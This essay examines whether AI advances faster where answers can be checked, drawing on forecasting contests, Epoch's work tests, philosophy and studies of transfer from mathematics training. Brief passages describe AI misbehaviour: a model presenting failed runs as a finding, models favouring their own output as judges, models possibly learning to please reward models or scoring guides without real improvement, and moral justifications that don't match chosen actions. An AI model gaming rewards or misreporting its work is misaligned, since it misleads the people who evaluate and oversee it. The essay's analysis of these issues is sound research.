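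Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models at long practical tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with human researchers.

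TasteVal and TASTE differ in whether a model gets feedback as it works, as well as in whether there is a check. In TasteVal, a model can try an idea, get a bad score and try something else, so it could do well with fairly poor instincts. In TASTE, it has to judge every proposal without seeing any results. A model could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second, so comparing them doesn't establish that AI has taste only where there is a check.

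Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that AI models were similarly weak at judging management research. Eleven leading models sorted research pitches into four levels of quality and averaged 31% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But models did far better after Gong and colleagues trained them on journals' decisions about which papers to publish. At least some of the weakness therefore comes from a lack of suitable training. People can provide that training without a ground truth for quality, if they accept agreement with journal editors as the goal.

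### Forecasting

Forecasting is the clearest case of AI catching up with highly skilled people even though each answer takes weeks or months to check. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI systems (bots) and people who forecast for a living or have excellent records. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

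| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots did worse in early 2025 than in 2024, but a year later the gap had almost disappeared. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which means two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 93% of the time. This implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could easily be 6 points in either direction but is very unlikely to be 20.

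The tie holds only for the ten best bots working as a team. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results on another test, which compared AI with people who have exceptional records in forecasting. *Not So Fast* is a sceptical reply from Good Judgment, a firm that sells such people's forecasts. The firm had not found that language models could match its forecasters in work for clients, though it admitted the sample was small. It also argued that a model that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. In one case its own forecasters ignored news that was not backed by any real signal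 from the US central bank, and they turned out to be right.

Good Judgment has a commercial reason to say this. It cited Metaculus contests that professionals had won by a large margin, but by the summer they were no longer doing so. Its point that the Metaculus questions are all short-term is harder to answer. A typical question from the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Nobody has tested bots on many ten-year questions whose answers they couldn't already have read, because language models haven't existed in this form for ten years.

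AI has progressed faster at forecasting than it would have if slow feedback always meant slow progress. Forecasters have enough past questions to make up for slow and noisy checks. Strategists lack enough past cases to do the same, so the forecasting results are weaker evidence about strategy than they might seem.

### Open-ended work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. People grade the output against the standard they would use for an employee, so the test can include tasks without a clean check. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of that standard on average. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

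In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This resembles the weakness in TasteVal. The code ran and a test suite would have found no errors, but the conclusion was wrong.

Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job. The items it meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

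In a November round with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for the argument because developers often use models as judges where they have no other check.

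Fable's 17-point lead over a model with the same benchmark index score also shows that the index is a poor measure of open-ended work. A rising index doesn't guarantee that this work is improving at the same speed.

However, AI has been improving at work that only people can grade. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as animations, architectural drawings and web apps. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a further large gain for Fable 5.2. Fable 5 still failed most of the projects, but its sixfold improvement on the first result suggests that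 the lack of an automatic check hasn't stopped progress.

Some of that rise could come from checkable parts of the work, such as whether a web app runs. Mowshowitz also notes that Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two tests in which a judge scores the finished work. That would fit the argument better if Fable had not done so well on the Remote Labor Index, which also relies on judges.

### Philosophy and ethics

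Broad benchmarks include some philosophy. MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that developers used for years, has sections on philosophy, formal logic and moral disputes, and by 2024 the leading models answered around 90% of the whole test correctly. But a question about what Kant believed can be answered from a textbook. Another section asks whether someone's behaviour is clearly wrong by ordinary American standards, which is a question about what people think. A model could answer both kinds of question perfectly without being able to improve on the views they ask about.

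Blind comparisons come a little closer to measuring AI's progress in philosophy. *Publishing Robots*, by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, cites a 2023 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained an early language model on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For each question, they showed 25 experts on Dennett five answers, one by Dennett and four by the model. The experts picked Dennett's answer about half the time, compared with the fifth expected from guessing. The result is impressive for such an old model, but it measures how much the answers sounded like Dennett, and a fluent imitation could still contain a bad argument.

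In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more thoughtful, trustworthy and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters were members of the public, so the study mainly shows that people like the model's advice, and they would also like advice from a model that had learnt to flatter them.

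The writer Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is one person's impression, without blind grading or a fixed set of questions, but it is plausible. If it is right, AI in 2026 is much further from the best people in philosophy than from the best in mathematics.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI is useful in their own research. Clay and Ontiveros were early enthusiasts. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, written when GPT-4 was new, they wrote that AI tools could do as much for philosophy as the invention of writing did. They imagined tools that would find relevant literature, turn arguments into formal logic, or answer as a particular philosopher would. Today's chatbots do all three at least passably.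 Clay and Ontiveros also predicted that such tools would lead philosophers to more true beliefs about philosophy, but nobody has a way to count those beliefs.

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that journals should seriously consider an excellent paper even if an AI wrote it. They set aside whether AI can write one yet. They expect AI to be especially good at noticing when authors are talking past each other, at surveying huge literatures and at the formal parts of philosophy, which have well-defined rules and goals. These expectations roughly match the argument from checkable feedback. They also want a human philosopher to vouch for each AI paper, partly so that journals aren't overwhelmed by submissions.

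By the summer of 2026, enough academic philosophers were using AI in their research to provoke a backlash. In an August blog post, *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, the philosopher Dan Kaufman complained that enthusiasts treat philosophy as accumulating truths, as if it didn't matter where an idea came from. Kaufman argues that philosophy, like literature, expresses a particular person's history, outlook and voice, and that it depends on conversation with other people. Kaufman also doubts that software can help anyone understand beauty or obligation when it can't feel or care about anything.

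If Kaufman is right, it may make no sense to ask whether AI has reached human level in philosophy, just as it would be odd to ask whether AI has reached human level at writing someone's diary. But people who ask how to treat insects or AI systems want a true answer, or at least a better one, so they will care about the quality of the reasoning wherever it came from.

One commenter on the post suggested a middle position. Philosophers may never agree on the right theory of mind, but they do learn which arguments fail and which objections a theory has to face. The commenter argued that AI should become extremely good at finding such results, because the work is largely a matter of trying objections against claims until one succeeds. The commenter compared this to AI mathematics, in which models try one standard technique after another, but the comparison leaves out the step where Lean, a proof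 checker, accepts or rejects each attempt.

### The trouble with comparing fields

Progress is easiest to measure where people can check answers, so philosophy may look slow partly because nobody is measuring it properly. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate is a single impression from 2026, and to find a rate of progress, you would need a similar estimate for the models of 2024. Without one, we can't tell whether AI has improved at philosophy as fast as it did at forecasting or has stagnated.

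Tests based on expert opinion also struggle to recognise an AI that is better than the experts. Suppose that each pair of proposals in TASTE has a truly better one, and that the recorded preferences and a fresh researcher are equally reliable and make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability q, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

and for this to equal 77%, q has to be about 87%. A perfect judge would then score 87%, because the other 13% of the recorded answers are wrong. That is only ten points above an ordinary researcher, or about the margin of error for the whole test. In mathematics, by contrast, a model that is better than everyone can simply produce a proof.

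"Human level" is an uneven yardstick too, because each test compares AI with different people.

| Test | What decides the score | Human comparison | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A scoring program | Best expert attempt on each task | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Metaculus, summer 2026 | What happened | Team of ten professionals | Statistical tie |
| Epoch's work test, November | People with a rubric | The standard for an employee | 82% of the standard |
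| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | A paid professional | 15.8% of projects for Fable 5 |
| TASTE | Researchers' preferences | Another researcher, at 77% | 60% |
| Philosophy | One writer's impression | Undergraduates and doctoral students | Between the two |

Human level is also easier to reach in some fields because people aren't very good at them. An AI could easily match the world's best predictor of coin flips, since nobody can beat 50%. Forecasting leaves more room for skill, but much of what happens in the world is luck, which limits how much better the best forecaster can be than a decent one. Matching professional forecasters may therefore take less skill than it sounds, whereas in mathematics people have been surpassing one another for thousands of years.

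Even within one field, the speed of progress depends on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. On the same eight tasks, they found that the quality of the final results, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, had doubled every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Probably no one could compare the speed of AI progress in topology and in ethics to within a factor of five.

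The most convincing comparisons keep the work the same and change how it is checked. METR graded the same code with tests and by reading it, and Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score. Both results support the argument, though the first is old and the second could be chance. In a similar test for philosophy, a panel of philosophers could grade unsigned essays by doctoral students, 2024 models and 2026 models, on questions that none of them had seen before. The grades would still be opinions, but unlike a single impression, they would show whether the models had improved at all.

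## Whether money, data or understanding explains the gap instead

Programming has excellent checks, but it also has customers who pay well, a huge stock of public code and a mature theory of how computers work. Philosophy has much less of each. The uneven progress of 2024–2026 could therefore match premise 1 and still have a different cause. Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" to look at in a task. But checkability might predict progress without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

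### Money

Wei Dai told Shah that customers might lead developers to favour technical ability. He expected spending on AI to follow the wider economy, which invests far more in technology than in philosophy. An objection Shah made about the larger number of technical papers also applies here. If people already put more effort into technology, doing the same with AI only continues the status quo.

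Suppose there are 100 human researchers in technology for every philosopher. If companies also run 100 AI researchers in technology for every AI philosopher, both fields get the same proportional boost. Money widens the gap only if AI companies favor technology over philosophy more than society already does. They probably do, because universities pay most philosophers, largely to teach, and AI companies' customers mostly pay for things other than philosophy. Some AI companies do employ a few philosophers, such as Carlsmith.

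Nobody has published a breakdown of the companies' spending by field. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, call data the least understood input to AI. Dzieza and Field (2025), in *Feeding the machine*, found no good statistics. Investors and insiders put spending on training data at over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies, and vendors told Dzieza and Field that software engineering was the largest field, followed by finance and consulting. Sean Cai, in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, lists finance, healthcare and law as the main targets for white-collar automation in January 2026.

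In early 2026 Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI about training environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores it. A task typically cost $200 to $2,000. Mathematics and code came first, and office work such as filing expense reports was growing quickly. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

Companies also pay experts directly. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions in medicine, law, linguistics, computer science, physics and other fields. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which supplies such experts, now earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million. One vendor told Dzieza and Field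 about a request for woodworking, and another advertises its Harvard historians. None of these accounts mentions philosophy, though the "other fields" could easily include it.

Companies do spend money in fields where work is hard to check. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that spending on photography, music and design has picked up. So philosophy may be left out partly because it lacks customers. But a founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". A budget is hard to justify when nobody can measure what it bought, so companies may neglect philosophy partly because they can't check it. We would expect low spending on philosophy under either explanation, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

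Law is a more informative case, because companies want legal skill and pay for it. If money were enough, AI progress in law should be keeping up with progress in code. But vendors told Dzieza and Field that law was proving less verifiable than other popular fields, and therefore harder to train models on. There is no universal test for whether a legal brief is good. However, the big orders for legal expertise are recent, so the spending hasn't had long to take effect.

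### Data

Shah and Dai disagreed about whether philosophy or technology has more data, and both meant text. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 allows a comparison with the pretraining text held constant, because OpenAI made it by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, GPT-4o. Patel and Kourabi (2025) say in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that the biggest gains came in verifiable fields. The company and the pretraining text were the same for both models, so a difference in pretraining text can't be the whole reason some fields gained more than others. Patel and Kourabi also say that OpenAI used the same base for o3 and the GPT-5 series, and so improved its models for 18 months without a new base model.

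This isn't a clean experiment, because OpenAI chose to train o1 on mathematics and code. A model gets better at what it practises, and o1 might have improved at law if OpenAI had had as much legal data in the form of exercises with reliable answers.

Checks make that kind of data much cheaper. Kourabi and Patel describe an automatic process that starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the change and passes after it, and if the change meets some other conditions. About 5% survive, leaving 21,336 tasks. Commissioning that many at the prices Barber and Denain heard would cost between $4 million and $43 million. Philosophy journals contain thousands of objections and replies, but a computer can't run a theory before and after a reply to see whether the reply worked.

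In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Cai distinguishes the ability to check a result from a steady supply of new checked examples. Biology and finance may have less of both than code does, partly because companies keep their records private. Code is strong on both, so it is a poor test of which matters more.

Plentiful text seems to be enough for ordinary competence. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes Katya, a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT and then took a job writing training data. Although nobody has an objective test for good advertising copy, AI learned to write it well enough to take Katya's job from a great deal of existing prose and people's ratings of its answers.

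### Understanding, and why AI drew bad hands

Dai also holds that people can build what they can formalise, and nobody has formalised philosophy. All three rival explanations appear in Wei Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024). Image generators at the time could paint a beautiful landscape and then give the person in it six fingers. Some of the reasons were peculiar to hands, which can take a huge number of poses and which a flat picture usually shows only in part. The others have counterparts in philosophy:

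| Factor | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples are scarce in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Many of the examples are unhelpful | Yes, most are tiny | Yes |
| Examples are a small share of all the data | Yes | Yes |
| People can easily make more good examples | Yes | No |
| People understand the principles | Yes | No |
| People can easily see whether AI is improving | Yes | No |

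Dai concluded that philosophy had many of the factors that made hands hard for AI to draw at the time, but none of those that would make them easy in the long run. By about spring 2025, Dai had added a comment that AI-drawn hands had "gotten a lot better". Dai's account predicts this improvement, because anyone can spot a badly drawn hand and developers can photograph more real ones. But the improvement would also fit an account based only on data, or only on understanding, because every remedy in the table was available for hands.

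The writer Gwern, who had worked on image generators, replied that people had been noticing badly drawn hands since about 2018 to 2020, and was surprised at how unwilling developers were to build special collections of hand pictures. Bad hands were as easy to see in 2020 as in 2025, so the check was available for years before anyone made full use of it. This suggests that attention and money mattered as well.

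In the same later comment, Dai showed four leading models a picture with eight fingers. Three answered ten and one answered twelve. A child can check that answer, so AI can be bad at even an easily checked task if nobody has trained a model to do it.

Another commenter suggested that the landscapes might be just as wrong as the hands, but that people are more sensitive to mistakes in hands. Dai answered that a human who could paint such landscapes would never draw such deformed hands. The commenter's idea is still worrying for philosophy, where most readers may miss subtle mistakes as easily as they miss mistakes in landscapes. AI philosophy would then look better than it is, and developers would get few complaints prompting them to improve it.

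Understanding a task can help developers even when it doesn't give them a way to do it. Logicians worked out precisely what counts as a proof, which made it possible to build Lean, a program that checks proofs, although nobody has a recipe for finding them. A theory of good philosophical reasoning might likewise be most useful for checking philosophical work. But people could recognise a badly drawn hand without knowing any anatomy. If philosophers can recognise good philosophy in the same way, developers may not need a theory of it.

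### Cases that pull the causes apart

The game of Go comes close to isolating the effect of checkable feedback. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player, even though the market for Go players is tiny, the program learned from no human games, and nobody could write down a general theory of what makes a move good. The program learned by playing millions of games against itself, and the rules determined who had won each one.

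The other cases are messier, and the entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Case | Good check | Strong market | Plenty of text | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | No | Not needed | Far better than people |
| Olympiad problems | Yes | No | Some | Excellent |
| Lean proofs in pure mathematics | Yes | No | Little | Major new theorems |
| Advertising copy | No | Yes | Yes | Good enough to cost people work |
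| Legal judgement | No | Yes | Yes | Harder to train than code |
| Management | No | Yes | Yes | No good measure |
| Literary criticism | No | No | Yes | Fluent, with no good measure of insight |

In the top three rows, AI has gone furthest without a strong market. Companies probably did spend heavily on mathematics, for prestige or because they hoped it would make models better at other things, but money alone doesn't explain why they picked mathematics. They seem to have picked it because its answers can be checked. Barber and Denain explain that mathematics tasks are relatively easy to produce because they need only a verifiable answer and no elaborate environment, though one of their interviewees thought demand for these tasks might now be shrinking.

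Literary criticism should be a good test of the data explanation, since people have been publishing it for centuries. If text were enough, AI should be noticing things in *Middlemarch* that generations of critics missed. It may be, but nobody has measured this, and critics would disagree about whether a new reading was an insight or an invention. So there is fairly strong evidence that AI can make a lot of progress with a good check even when it lacks the other advantages, but much weaker evidence that it can't get as far without a check.

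One guess that fits most of the table is that training on text and ratings brings a model up to the level of a competent professional, while a reliable way to check its answers lets it surpass the people it learned from. Bentham's Bulldog places AI's level in philosophy between that of undergraduates and doctoral students, which fits this guess but is also what we would expect if developers had simply neglected philosophy.

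### If a laboratory spent a billion dollars on philosophy

To train AI in subjects like consulting, companies pay professionals to write detailed scoring guides. Dzieza and Field report that a single guide often takes 10 hours or more. At $100 an hour, a billion dollars would buy 10 million hours of philosophers' time, enough for a million guides at 10 hours each. Writing them would take the nearly 1,800 philosophers who answered the PhilPapers Survey almost three years of full-time work. Yet a billion dollars is only about 5% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026.

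If money is the main cause, AI should improve at philosophy about as fast as at other expert work that gets similar funding. If the problem is a shortage of text, good new writing by philosophers should help, even if they never grade the model's answers. If the problem is a lack of understanding, the guides should do little, and the money would be better spent on metaphilosophy.

If missing ground truth is the main cause, the model's grades should rise at first and then become a poor measure of the quality of its essays. The essays would please the philosophers who wrote the guides, but other philosophers would find as many flaws in them as before. A laboratory could test for this by paying a few hundred philosophers who had no part in the training to criticize and grade the essays. A growing gap between the two groups' grades would suggest that the model was learning to satisfy the guides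 without getting better at philosophy.

In ethics, a utilitarian and a Kantian might write scoring guides that give the same essay opposite scores, and the laboratory would have to choose one or average them. Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere told Dzieza and Field that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and is not very good at finding solutions when conflicting values have to coexist. Hiring more philosophers would help the laboratory measure the disagreement more accurately, but it would not settle it.

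The explanation matters because money can fix neglect. Dai's 2024 post imagines "a saner civilization" in which philosophy professors work alongside AI researchers and good ideas win massive prizes. Dai wrote that more people were actually visibly working on AI's ability to draw hands than on its philosophy. The imagined prizes come with "infrastructure to filter out the inevitable deluge of bad ideas", which money may not be able to buy.

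A commenter on the post asked whether good philosophical examples exist but are hard to collect, or whether people can't tell which examples are good. Dai gave some weight to both explanations. If experts can identify good examples given enough time and pay, much of the gap comes from neglect, and a determined funder could start closing it now. Otherwise, spending a billion dollars might mostly produce mistakes that are more persuasive.

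## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

An AI that learns to reason well about mathematics, code and forecasts may then be able to reason well about everything else, including philosophy. If so, philosophy needs no check of its own, a laboratory doesn't need to spend anything on it, and premise 3 is false. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument, because a similar transfer of skill has already happened in humans.

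### The human precedent

Selection for survival and reproduction gave humans a general ability to reason, which also turned out to work on philosophy, even though being right about questions such as Newcomb's problem didn't help our ancestors have more children. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI might acquire philosophical competence "by default" in the same way. Developers, unlike evolution, are trying to build systems that think clearly, so AIs should eventually do better than people at philosophy.

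Bentham's Bulldog is unsure whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to philosophy. Careful reasoning might only make a person's beliefs consistent, and someone who starts from the wrong assumptions can end up consistently wrong. Another worry is that an AI that has never felt pain might be unable to see what is bad about it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already describe pointless, intense pain as bad. This is weak evidence, since a model that only imitated people would do the same.

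In the 2019 exchange, Shah expected, by analogy with evolution, that AI would have a roughly human profile of abilities. He had in mind systems like OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to win video games, and the early language model GPT-2. Dai thought it risky to count on this when nobody knows why humans acquired philosophical ability, and asked what people would do if they reached human-level AI and found that it lacked that ability.

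Dai's reply is stronger than it may sound, because the human precedent shows that philosophical ability can arise without a check, but not how often it does. Humans are a single case, and a biased one, since only a species that can do philosophy can ask where the ability came from. If a hundred intelligent species had evolved and only one could do philosophy, its members would still look back and see one success in one attempt.

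AI's mix of strengths and weaknesses in 2026 doesn't look very human either. GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index, also mistook the failed runs in its own experiment for a key finding. A person that good at mathematics would probably have noticed the mistake. Shah's prediction was about training that develops abilities broadly, and companies have since added an enormous amount of practice on checkable problems.

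### From mathematics to other fields

Researchers can test for transfer by training a model on one kind of task and measuring it on others. Transfer clearly happens between checkable fields. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on algorithmic puzzles improved by 29.1% on algebra and 22.3% on geometry without seeing any problems from either.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked further afield. They tested over 20 released models that were good at mathematics and found that most had failed to carry their gains over to other work. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. Another learned by distillation from a stronger model's solutions. These are some of their scores, in per cent:

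| Test | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Conversation about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
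| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

How well the skill carries over depends heavily on the training method. The model learned almost as much competition mathematics from distillation as from reinforcement learning. But distillation lowered its average on four tests that need little reasoning, including the last three in the table, from 45.7% to 21.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.2%.

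Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, which divides the average relative gain on the other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the four tests that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning gives

51.6% / 175.9% = 0.293

or about 29 on their scale, where 100 would mean that the other tests gained as much as mathematics. But most of this comes from the conversation test, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. A model that gets 10% on questions about a passage in front of it is probably failing to answer in the expected form. Without that test, the index drops to about 5.

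Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more useful comparison for this argument because it includes tasks with no answer key. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts for each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers, and another on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring its replies. The last two columns below show how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent.

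| Training | MATH-500 | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 80.5 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The copy trained on mathematics got better at open-ended requests, but its gain was only 45% of the chat copy's on one test and 71% on the other. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 43% and 59%. More checkable practice didn't seem to help. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, from many fields, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as the mathematics copy. Training on mathematics after chat lowered the score on one open-ended test by nine points and barely changed the other.

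Surprisingly, the chat copy became about as good at mathematics and code as the copy that had practised mathematics. This would make sense if reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a small model already has, because almost any sensible reward might then work. In that case, the results show that two kinds of training can bring out the same existing ability, not that a skill moved from one field to another.

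The open-ended scores may also overstate the quality of the chat copy's answers, because the reward model and the judge are both meant to predict what people prefer. The chat copy may have learned what raises the judge's scores as well as how to give better answers. Yin and colleagues found the same order with a different judge and after adjusting for length and formatting, but these checks would not necessarily reveal a judge's bias toward plausible nonsense.

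### Does checkable practice harm other work?

Some researchers worry that rewarding correct answers makes models less inventive. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes a "creative collapse", in which a model comes to rely on a handful of patterns. That would be bad for philosophy, where useful ideas are often ones that few people would have thought of.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports little change in the variety of answers from one of its models that had only had reinforcement learning on mathematics. On creative writing prompts, the model scored 0.543 for variety, compared with 0.540 for the base model. On prompts about contested values, variety fell slightly, from 0.408 to 0.393.

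Training on checkable tasks can even help with creative work if the task is well chosen. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a checkable word-association task improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, and models of all three sizes got better at writing stories. The two smaller models, though, used a less varied vocabulary on one test, where the smallest model's score fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

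Reasoning at length before answering, which models learn to do largely from checkable problems, seems to help less with writing than with mathematics. *R2-Write* (2026) compares several models with and without it and finds noticeably smaller gains on two writing tests. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives DeepSeek-R1 as a more hopeful example, since R1 wrote very well although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning problems. But DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for general helpfulness, so its writing skill can't be attributed entirely to training on those problems.

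### How close these tests come to philosophy

The other fields in Huan and colleagues' study are science, code, planning, medicine, reading, common sense, following instructions and factual accuracy. All of them have answer keys, because the researchers needed them to measure transfer. The chat requests in Yin and colleagues' study have no answer key, but helping someone write an email is still very different from deciding whether insects have moral standing.

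Tests of moral reasoning are closer to philosophy. *MoReBench* (2025) scores models on how they reason through moral problems, and finds that their scores in mathematics, code and general reasoning poorly predict how well they do. Models averaged 85.1% for avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9% for the logical process of their reasoning. If mathematical training taught a general skill, we would expect it to show up first in logic. But the study only compares finished models, so it can't rule out that the training helped all of them.

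*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) finds that models match or exceed human experts at identifying the morally relevant facts of a case and weighing the considerations, at least when researchers ask in the right way. Some smaller models also do well, which suggests that much of this ability is learned from text and doesn't depend on the most advanced training.

Dai's old worry, that AI might only appear to help with philosophy, also has some support. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) applied a psychologist's scale of moral development to 13 models. Regardless of model size, nearly all the answers used the language of the two highest stages, which few people reach, and some models gave justifications that didn't fit the actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that models learn the phrases of mature moral thought from alignment training, though it doesn't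 prove the cause.

Practice on mathematics transfers well to similar checkable work and partly to everyday open-ended work, but how much it transfers to ethics is unknown. A better experiment would train two copies of a large model, one with far more practice on checkable tasks than the other, and have philosophers grade the models' essays blind, though this would show only which essays the philosophers preferred.

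### Better base models

Skill at checkable tasks could also improve AI's philosophy indirectly, without anyone having to score philosophical arguments. Engineers could use an AI that is good at code to help build the next base model, which would then be better at predicting everything people write, including philosophy.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives a reason to take this seriously. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most methods in AI are just "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. OpenAI measures this with log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". You do this for every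 token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower loss means better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the right tokens is e^(−loss), so it rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the mathematics model.

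*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.7. Reaching that level from 0.76 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

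It isn't clear that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI says only that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. The first step of the indirect route may therefore be just beginning.

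OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, which isn't representative of writing in general. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives figures for other kinds of text. As the company increased computing about a thousandfold, its models' loss fell by 21% on private code, 27% on research papers and 34% on mathematical reasoning. Magic didn't test philosophy, but its models improved at more than code.

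A model that gets better at predicting text should also get better at philosophy, up to a point. To predict how a good philosopher will answer an objection, it has to follow the argument. But if a philosopher is about to make a common mistake, the most accurate prediction is that mistake. A perfect predictor would be equally good at continuing brilliant papers and bad ones, so developers would still have to get it to produce the brilliant kind. In mathematics, they can do this by checking whether its answers are correct.

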